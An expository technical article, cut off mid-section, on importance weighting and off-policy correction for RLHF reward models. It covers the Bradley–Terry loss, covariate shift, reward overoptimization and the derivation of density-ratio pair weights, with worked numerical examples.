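# Importance-Weighted and Off-Policy-Corrected Reward Model Training

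## What goes wrong when a reward model scores text unlike its training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model that only continues text to answer requests in ways people like. Developers collect human choices between pairs of responses, fit a neural network called a reward model to those choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model changes during training while the human choices stay the same, so the reward model eventually scores text of a kind that hardly occurs in its own training data. Importance weighting and off-policy correction are two names for one attempt to fix this problem.

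### The training pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern that most later work follows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise its reward model score on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter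 GPT-3.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is a language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The data policy is the model that wrote the responses the annotators saw, and the current policy is the model at its current point in training.

Why ask people to compare? As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, it is often much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual way from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ for the other one and $r$ for the score. The model then assumes

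$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that returns a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the $N$ recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

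$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Every pair has the same weight, $1/N$, whether or not the policy would still generate similar responses.

In the PPO stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that did better than expected. The score is not the whole reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with the reward

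$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the supervised model it started from. Averaged over the responses that the current policy writes, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A response that the current policy is 20 times likelier to write than the supervised model was loses about $3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs from drifting too far from those that the reward model has seen.

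### A fixed reward model and a moving policy

The second reason involves admitting that the problem exists. At the first PPO update, the current policy is the supervised model, and its responses are similar to those annotators compared. Each update then moves some probability toward responses with higher scores. In principle, a developer can label the new responses, and Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons still came from the supervised policies. Late in training, a typical response may be one that the supervised model would almost never have written. The reward model still scores it, with no indication that the network is extrapolating.

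Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. In RLHF, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the annotator's choice. The mix of responses changes, but annotators would judge the new ones by the same standard as the old. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls this "the alignment analogue of covariate shift" and explains why it is worse than the textbook case. When a diagnostic model built at one hospital is used at another, the new patients aren't selected for the model's mistakes. Policy training, however, makes any response that the reward model overrates more probable, and harder optimization moves the responses further from the labelled ones.

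Answer length is the usual example. Suppose longer answers are nearly always better in the labelled data. The reward model learns a score that rises with length, so PPO makes answers longer. At some point outside the training data, extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising. Experiments of this kind at OpenAI did produce very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Earlier, Stiennon and colleagues found the same bias directly in a reward model. They had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

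### Overoptimization and the gold model

Stiennon and colleagues also trained summarization policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavier optimization human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

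Human judgments are too expensive to trace such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with scores from a reward model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the gold model, and treated its score as the true objective. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labeled the one with the higher gold score as the winner. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model can score any amount of text without more human labeling, they could track both the gold score and the proxy score during optimization.

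The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Overoptimization is the name for the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score stalls or drops. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, with $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later loss. The peak lies where $\log d=a/b-1$, so a smaller $b$ lets the policy move further before the gold score starts to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There they fitted a similar curve, $d\,(a-bd)$. They chose this form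 using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$, which is decent evidence that it does more than fit the data it was chosen on.

Distribution shift is only one reason a proxy can mislead. Suppose a proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise. Picking high proxy scores then partly means picking lucky noise, so the gold score rises by less than the proxy does (half as much, if the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance). Simple noise like this cannot make the gold score peak and then decline. Gao and colleagues expected that the decline came mostly from responses leaving the proxy's training distribution, where the link between proxy and gold weakens, but they did not isolate this effect experimentally. A correction for distribution shift can be expected to help with the decline, but much less with plain noise.

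Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, as ending the run early would have done, which casts some doubt on the standard practice of using it. They warned that the finding might depend on their training settings, but it fits the mechanism, since the penalty keeps the policy near the old data without making the reward model more accurate further out.

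All of this is now several years old, and the setup has limits. The gold model and its proxies share an architecture, so their errors may resemble each other more than a person's and a network's would. Labelers who choose what merely looks right fall outside it altogether. The gold-model method has nevertheless become a common way to test remedies, and the problem it exposed is still an open one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call it reward shift, and describe a feedback loop in which optimization amplifies the reward model's errors. They bound the damage as

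$$\big|\,\text{average learned reward}-\text{average true reward}\,\big|\;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},$$

with both averages taken over the current policy's responses. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution. $C$ is the root mean square, over that same distribution, of the density ratio, meaning the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the data policy. Say that a certain style of answer made up 1% of the data policy's output and makes up 50% of the current policy's, with nothing else changed. The ratio is 50 for that style and about 0.5 for everything else, and $C$ comes to about 5. The reward model's average error may then be up to five times its typical error on the old data. The inequality gives a ceiling, and actual errors can lie well below it.

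### Reweighting the old comparisons

The straightforward remedy is to have annotators compare the current policy's own responses and train the reward model on the new labels, so that it again scores text like its training data. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, provided that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances of the rounds add up to $d$. But Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours for a single summarization dataset.

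Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to keep the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. In the Bradley–Terry loss every pair has the same influence. They multiply the loss of pair $i$ by an importance weight $w_i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

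which is large if the current policy is likelier than the data policy to write the two responses, and small if it is less likely to (the exact formula follows from the density ratios). Then they refit the reward model, and policy training continues against the new one. New labels add judgments about what the policy writes now, at the price of annotators' time, whereas reweighting costs only computation and has to make do with the judgments already on file. The computation is not trivial either. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider retraining a reward model at every iteration prohibitive, and Ackermann and colleagues refit theirs only at long intervals.

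In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 comparisons, 950 pair two short answers, and annotators mostly chose the longer one. The other 50 pair two long answers, and annotators mostly chose the shorter one. A reward model whose score can only rise or only fall with length will fit the 950 pairs and reward longer answers. If the current policy now writes long answers, large importance weights on the 50 pairs make the model reward shorter answers instead. This is right for the policy's current text but wrong for the short answers it no longer writes. A reward model flexible enough to fit both groups would have less need of the weights. If annotators had never compared two long answers, there would be no such pairs to weight up.

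"Off-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning. Data are on-policy if the policy being trained produced them and off-policy if another policy did. PPO is on-policy in that it samples fresh responses from the current policy at every step, but the comparisons used to train its reward model are off-policy from the first update onward. PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and corrects its policy updates for this by multiplying each response's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. It caps the ratio to keep the steps small. Ackermann and colleagues apply a related ratio one stage earlier, when fitting the reward model, where standard RLHF makes no correction.

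Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model and with PPO. Their method, DPO, uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty has a known form, so that $\beta$ times the log ratio between the policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can stand in for the score in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

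DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy during training, so its data become off-policy as soon as the policy changes. It, too, weights every pair equally.

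## When does a shift in the responses bias the reward model?

A reward model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the truth everywhere, and misspecified if no setting does. Given enough data, a correctly specified model trained with equal weights is unbiased however far the policy has moved from the data, but a shift in the responses can badly bias a misspecified one.

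### Shimodaira's result

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered data whose inputs follow a different distribution from the population's, as in a survey that samples some groups too heavily. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. Shimodaira multiplied each observation's log-likelihood by a weight and derived the weights that best predict outputs for the whole population. With unlimited data, the best weight for a misspecified model is the density ratio, which is the input's density in the population divided by its density in the sample. For a correctly specified model, the best weight is the same for every observation. At moderate sample sizes the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira gave a criterion for picking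 it from the data.

The Bradley–Terry loss is a negative log-likelihood, so this applies to reward models. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof of the correctly specified case. Take one prompt with two responses. If annotators choose response A with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. A correctly specified model has parameters that give $q=p$ for every pair at once. Those parameters minimize the loss on each pair separately, so they also minimize it on any mixture of pairs, whether the data policy or the current policy wrote them. A misspecified model cannot match every pair. Its best fit is a compromise in which common pairs count for more than rare ones, and a new mixture of pairs means a new compromise.

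Using the weights when they aren't needed adds variance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this for linear regression by raising the density ratio to a power $\lambda$, where $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary unweighted fit and $\lambda=1$ gives full weighting. If the model is correctly specified, the fit converges to the same coefficients for every $\lambda$, and the unweighted fit has the lowest expected error on the target population because weighting only adds noise. If the model is misspecified, the coefficients depend on $\lambda$, and any $\lambda$ below 1 may converge to the wrong ones.

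Shimodaira's optimality result for the unweighted fit compares it only with weighted versions of itself, and only with unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both limits. They proved that, once a correctly specified model has enough data, no method of any kind can beat the unweighted fit's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. One of their worked cases is logistic regression. A Bradley–Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of $d$ features is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so the case is close to ours. They moved the inputs a distance $r$ in a direction that has no bearing on the label. Up to a logarithmic factor, the extra loss on the new inputs is then at most of order

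$$\frac{d+r^2}{n},$$

with $n$ the number of labelled examples. With 100 features and a shift of 30, matching the accuracy without a shift takes roughly ten times the data. So a shift does hurt a correctly specified model, but more of the old data cures it. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues showed that there are cases in which the unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer and the weighted fit to the right one. Their guarantee for weighting requires a cap on the density ratio. The unweighted fit needs no such cap.

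### An example with answer length

Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length $\ell$ in words and peaks at 100:

$$r^*(\ell)=-\left(\frac{\ell-100}{30}\right)^2.$$

Suppose an answer of 100 words has reward 0, answers of 70 or 130 words have −1, and answers of 40 or 160 words have −4. The reward model can only give a score proportional to length, so it is misspecified. If annotators compare answers of 40, 70 and 100 words, with each pairing equally likely, and choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, minimizing the expected loss gives a slope of +1.76 points per 30 words. The reward model therefore prefers longer answers. If annotators compare answers of 100, 130 and 160 words instead, the slope is −1.76 by symmetry. The table adds a reward model that also has a squared-length term, which makes it correctly specified. For comparison, always predicting 50% would give a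 loss of 0.69.

| Reward model | Loss on 40, 70 and 100 words | Loss on 100, 130 and 160 words |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, trained on short answers | 0.32 | 2.25 |
| Length only, trained on long answers | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| Length and squared length, trained on either | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Suppose we optimize a policy against the model trained on short answers, and the data policy's lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 70 words and a standard deviation of 15, so nearly all of them lie between 40 and 100. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then has the same spread and a mean about $13/\beta$ words higher. At $\beta=1$ the average length is 83 words, and the average true reward has risen from −1.25 to −0.56. At $\beta=0.44$ the average length is 100 words and the true reward peaks at −0.25. At $\beta=0.2$ the average length is 136 words and the true reward is −1.68,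 worse than at the start, although the proxy score has kept rising. A policy that starts at 130 words and trains against the other length-only model shortens its answers instead. Its true reward improves until it reaches 100 words, then falls as the answers get shorter still.

Retraining the length-only model with full importance weights at 136 words would turn its slope negative and push the policy back toward shorter answers. If the weights were updated after every small step, the slope would shrink as the average length neared 100 words, and with a weak penalty the policy would settle near that length. Both results depend on the few long answers in the old data. Under the bell curve, about 1 comparison in 1,900 has two answers longer than 100 words, or about 50 in a dataset of 100,000.

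The model with the squared term needs no weights. It learns from the short answers that going from 40 to 70 words gains 3 points and going from 70 to 100 gains 1. A quadratic curve with these gains must then lose 1 point and then 3, so the model scores answers of 130 and 160 words correctly without having seen either length. However, this extrapolation magnifies noise. If the estimates of the two observed gains have independent errors of the same size, the error in the predicted change is 2.2 times as large from 100 to 130 words and 3.6 times as large from 130 to 160. These errors shrink with more comparisons, in line with the result of Ge and colleagues.

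The length-only model would be hard to detect using held-out comparisons from the data policy, since its loss on them is 0.32 and a perfect model's is 0.29. According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that, under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with a large regret, meaning a large shortfall in true reward from the best policy.

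### The inconsistency argument

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into an argument about RLHF as a whole. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ for the expected Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs that policy $\pi$ writes. Let $\pi_1$ be the data policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that minimize the loss under $\pi_1$ and $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimize it under $\pi_i$. Ordinary training, given more and more comparisons, approaches $\theta^\circ$. But the policy update at stage $i$ needs scores for responses from $\pi_i$, for which $\theta^*$ is the best available choice. Since $\theta^*$ is the minimizer,

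$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

An estimator is inconsistent if even unlimited data fails to bring it to the value it is meant to estimate, and ordinary reward model training is, they argue, an inconsistent estimator of $\theta^*$. The error carries over into the policy gradient,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}\big[A_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(y\mid x)\big],$$

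where the advantage $A_\theta$ is how far a response's reward lies above the policy's average for that prompt. With the wrong $\theta$ the advantages are generally wrong too, and the policy moves in a wrong direction. In the length example the two losses are 2.25 and 0.32 when the current policy writes 100 to 160 words, and the sign of the advantage is wrong as well: an unusually long answer gets a positive one.

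The inequality alone proves little, because it holds by definition and allows equality. Ackermann and colleagues say that the two sides are equal when the policies are the same, which is typically true only at the first training step. The two sides are also equal for a correctly specified model, whatever the policies. The left side is strictly larger under a further assumption, that the reward model generally cannot represent the human reward. Ackermann and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and describe their account as covariate shift under misspecification.

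One reason to assume that a reward model is misspecified is that it is a network of limited size trained to imitate something much more complicated, the judgment of many people. Ge and colleagues argue instead that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately correctly specified. Their theorems cover parametric models with a single best fit, though, and a large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the old comparisons equally well and disagree on new ones. Whether weights help such a network is a separate question. In a toy demonstration, Ackermann and colleagues ensured misspecification by training a network with one hidden layer of four units on a reward with many peaks. Weighted retraining then brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

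Deterministic labels are another, less obvious source of misspecification. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner, rather than drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite difference in scores, so a reward model with finite scores cannot match these labels exactly, even if it ranks every pair correctly. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice.

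The last step of the argument is about where policy training ends up. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the policy parameters that maximize the return under the reward model $\theta^\circ$, and $\phi^*$ those that maximize it under $\theta^*$. Then $J(\phi^\circ,\theta^*)\le J(\phi^*,\theta^*)$. This is again true by definition, and it compares returns under $\theta^*$ rather than under the human reward. That difference matters in the length example. For a policy that writes 136 words on average, $\theta^*$ gives shorter answers higher rewards, so a policy that fully optimized it would write almost nothing. $\theta^*$ is therefore a good guide for the next few updates but a bad final objective. Ackermann and colleagues say that correcting the reward model doesn't mean RLHF will converge to an optimal policy.

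### What the error bound allows

What they do prove is that weighted training finds $\theta^*$, as measured by loss, if the data are plentiful enough. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the result of weighted training on $N$ pairs. Suppose no weight exceeds $W$ and the loss on a single pair never exceeds $C_l$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

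$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward models under consideration can fit random labels on $N$ pairs. It goes to zero as $N$ grows for parametric models with bounded parameter norm. The cap on the loss holds if scores are bounded. For example, with scores between −2.5 and 2.5, the loss on a pair is at most about 5.

Both terms on the right are proportional to $W$. Suppose $N=100{,}000$, $C_l=5$ and $\delta=0.05$. With $W=1$ the second term is 0.04. With $W=50$ it is 2.1, three times the loss of a model that always predicts 50%, and reducing it to 0.04 would take 2,500 times as many comparisons. Even 50 is a modest maximum weight. In the length example, once the average length has reached 136 words, a 130-word answer is about 2,800 times more likely under the current policy than under the data policy. For large shifts, the theorem therefore guarantees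 very little at any realistic $N$, though weighted training can do much better than this worst-case bound. Later work judges how much data is effectively left by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative.

Ackermann and colleagues also ask how much worse ordinary training is than weighted training. Let $\hat\theta$ be the result of ordinary training on the same pairs. They derive

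$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}(\hat\theta)}_{a}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}(\theta^*)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)}_{b}$$

and say that $a$ and $b$ are both positive whenever the policies differ, by the definition of the minimizers, and do not vanish with unlimited data. From this they conclude that the gap may be nonzero, which in their view demonstrates the benefit of weighting.

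The claim about the signs doesn't hold. A minimizer has a lower loss than other parameters on the same distribution, while $a$ compares the same parameters on two distributions, and so does $b$. The definition fixes only the sign of the sum. Rearranged, the sum is

$$\big[\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\big]+\big[\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}(\theta^*)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}(\hat\theta)\big],$$

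where the left bracket cannot be negative, and the right one cannot be either once there is enough data for $\hat\theta$ to reach the minimum under $\pi_1$. For a correctly specified model with unlimited data, $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are equally good on every pair, so $b=-a$. If the true reward model from the length example moves from the mixed short pairs, where its loss is 0.29, to pairs of 70 and 100 words only, where annotators' choices are harder to predict and its loss is 0.58, then $a$ is +0.29 and $b$ is −0.29. The sum is zero, and weighting brings nothing.

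Even if both terms were positive, an upper bound on the gap that stays above zero wouldn't show that the gap itself is positive. But the conclusion follows from another argument. With unlimited data, $\hat\theta$ does as well as $\theta^\circ$ and, by the theorem, $\tilde\theta$ does as well as $\theta^*$ if $W$ is finite. The gap is then exactly $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$, which is positive if $\theta^\circ$ doesn't minimize the loss under the current policy. In the length example it is 1.93. So weighting has an advantage in the limit, but only when the reward model is misspecified.

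### The coverage coefficient

The ceiling that Tang and colleagues put on reward shift doesn't require misspecification, since it takes the reward model's errors as given. Let $e(x,y)$ be the learned reward minus the true reward and $\rho(x,y)$ the density ratio. The average error under the current policy equals the average of $\rho\,e$ over the reward model's training distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then splits it in two:

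$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\rho\,e]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\rho^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}\;=\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(\rho-1)^2]$ measures how much the density ratio varies. It is zero if the current policy has the same response distribution as the data policy, and it grows quickly if the current policy often produces responses that were rare in the training data. Tang and colleagues call $C=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ the coverage coefficient. In their bound, it multiplies $\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$, the reward model's typical error on the old responses. If this error is zero, the bound is also zero, however much the policy has shifted.

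The inequality is tight when the size of the errors is proportional to the density ratio, that is, when the reward model is most wrong about the responses the policy has moved toward most. A shift unrelated to the errors would rarely match them this way. Policy training might come closer to equality, since it moves the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

The coefficient soon grows too large for the ceiling on the error to be useful, though. It is at least $e^{\text{KL}/2}$, where KL is the current policy's KL divergence from the data policy. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the average error can never exceed 1. If the typical error on the old data is 0.1, the ceiling reaches 1 at a coefficient of 10, and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats always makes the coefficient at least that large. Ackermann and colleagues plot their policies' gold scores over tens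 of nats. In the length example, the policy that averages 136 words is under 10 nats from the data policy, and its coefficient is about 15,000. Computing $L_{\text{train}}$ also requires the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues note, pairwise labels don't normally reveal.

They also bound the coefficient by the product of two numbers, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. The prompt number is the root mean square ratio of a prompt's probability in use to its probability in the labelled data. The response number is the root mean square density ratio of the responses, taken for the prompt where this is largest. Reweighting of the kind Ackermann and colleagues propose corrects only for the change in responses, because they assume the distribution of prompts is unchanged. It would not help a reward model trained on requests for summaries and then used on requests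 for code.

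## How is the weight of a preference pair derived?

The weight that Ackermann and colleagues put on a preference pair follows from the way such a pair comes about. A prompt $x$ arrives with probability $p(x)$. A policy $\pi$ writes two responses to it, $y_1$ and $y_2$, independently of each other. An annotator compares them, and the label $c$ is 1 if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and −1 if the annotator prefers $y_2$. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) do in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, gives the joint probability of the whole record:

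$$P_\pi(x,y_1,y_2,c)=p(x)\;\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi(y_2\mid x)\;P(c\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

The policy appears only in the two middle factors.

### Dividing one joint probability by the other

The Bradley–Terry loss on one record is $\ell_\theta=-\log\sigma\big(c\,[r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)$. Its average should run over pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$, but the records come from the data policy $\pi_1$. With sums over all prompts, responses and labels,

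$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta)&=\sum P_{\pi_i}(x,y_1,y_2,c)\;\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,c)\\
&=\sum P_{\pi_1}(x,y_1,y_2,c)\;\frac{P_{\pi_i}(x,y_1,y_2,c)}{P_{\pi_1}(x,y_1,y_2,c)}\;\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,c)\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[\,w(x,y_1,y_2)\;\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,c)\,\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of the loss under the current policy. The second multiplies and divides by the same number. The third reads the sum as an average over records that the data policy produces, with the fraction as a weight $w$. Written out, the fraction is

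$$w=\frac{p(x)\,\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{p(x)\,\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)}=\frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}=\rho(x,y_1)\,\rho(x,y_2).$$

The prompt and label terms cancel, so the weight $w$ is the product of the two responses' density ratios and is the same whichever response won. The average of $w\,\ell_\theta$ over the recorded pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the reward model's loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the same product for DPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, and prove that it makes the offline loss an unbiased estimate of the online one.

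The second line divides by $P_{\pi_1}$, so the data policy must give a positive probability to everything the current policy can write. Language models always meet this condition in theory because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, their output layer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In practice, a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the data policy won't appear among the 278,496 pairs they trained on.

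*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that covariate shift also biases cross-validation, and that weighting the held-out losses in the same way corrects this. A developer who uses held-out pairs from the data policy to choose between two reward models should therefore weight those pairs too.

### Terse, detailed and padded responses

Suppose that all responses to a prompt are terse, detailed or padded, and that each kind covers many different texts. The data policy writes them with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Policy training has found that the reward model likes padding, and the current policy's probabilities are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The ratios are then 1/6 for terse, 0.857 for detailed and 12 for padded. (Computing such ratios for real text is a separate problem.) In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the expected numbers are:

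| Pair | Comparisons | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| terse–terse | 3,600 | 0.028 | 1% |
| terse–detailed | 4,200 | 0.14 | 6% |
| detailed–detailed | 1,225 | 0.73 | 9% |
| terse–padded | 600 | 2 | 12% |
| detailed–padded | 350 | 10.3 | 36% |
| padded–padded | 25 | 144 | 36% |

The last column matches exactly how often the current policy would produce each kind of pair, as the derivation predicts. Comparisons between a padded response and another kind, which could teach the reward model that padding is bad, make up 9.5% of the dataset but 48% of the weight. However, 25 comparisons between two padded responses carry as much weight as 3,600 unweighted ones, and the effective sample size of the 10,000 pairs is only about 180.

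This is still a small shift. The current policy is 1.27 nats from the data policy, while Ackermann and colleagues' policies move by tens of nats. How large the weights get also depends on the kind of shift. For best-of-$n$ sampling from a reference model $\pi_1$, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the density as

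$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_1(y\mid x),$$

where $Q(y)$ is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Since $Q$ is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds $n$, a fact that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses to bound the error of a reward model under best-of-$n$. Best-of-8 lies 1.20 nats from the reference model, about as far as the current policy in the example, yet no pair weight can exceed 64. Reinforcement learning comes with no such cap.

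Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, a variant of DPO, derive a weight without a denominator. They imagine picking a prompt from the dataset, letting the current policy write two responses, and keeping the pair only if the dataset contains a label for it. After enough repetitions, every recorded pair turns up in proportion to $\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)$, so they use this product as the weight. But the data policy determined which pairs have labels, and Ackermann and colleagues show that the product alone is a correct off-policy weight only if the data policy was equally likely to write every response. In the example, weighting the 10,000 comparisons by this product would train the reward model as if the policy wrote 31% terse, 54% detailed and 15% padded responses. This is closer to the current policy than the raw data, but still far from its actual proportions of 10%,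 30% and 60%.

### When the prompts differ

The prompt term cancels only if policy training draws on the same mix of prompts as the labelled data. If the mixes differ, the weight gains a factor:

$$w=\frac{p_{\text{RL}}(x)}{p_{\text{RM}}(x)}\;\rho(x,y_1)\,\rho(x,y_2),$$

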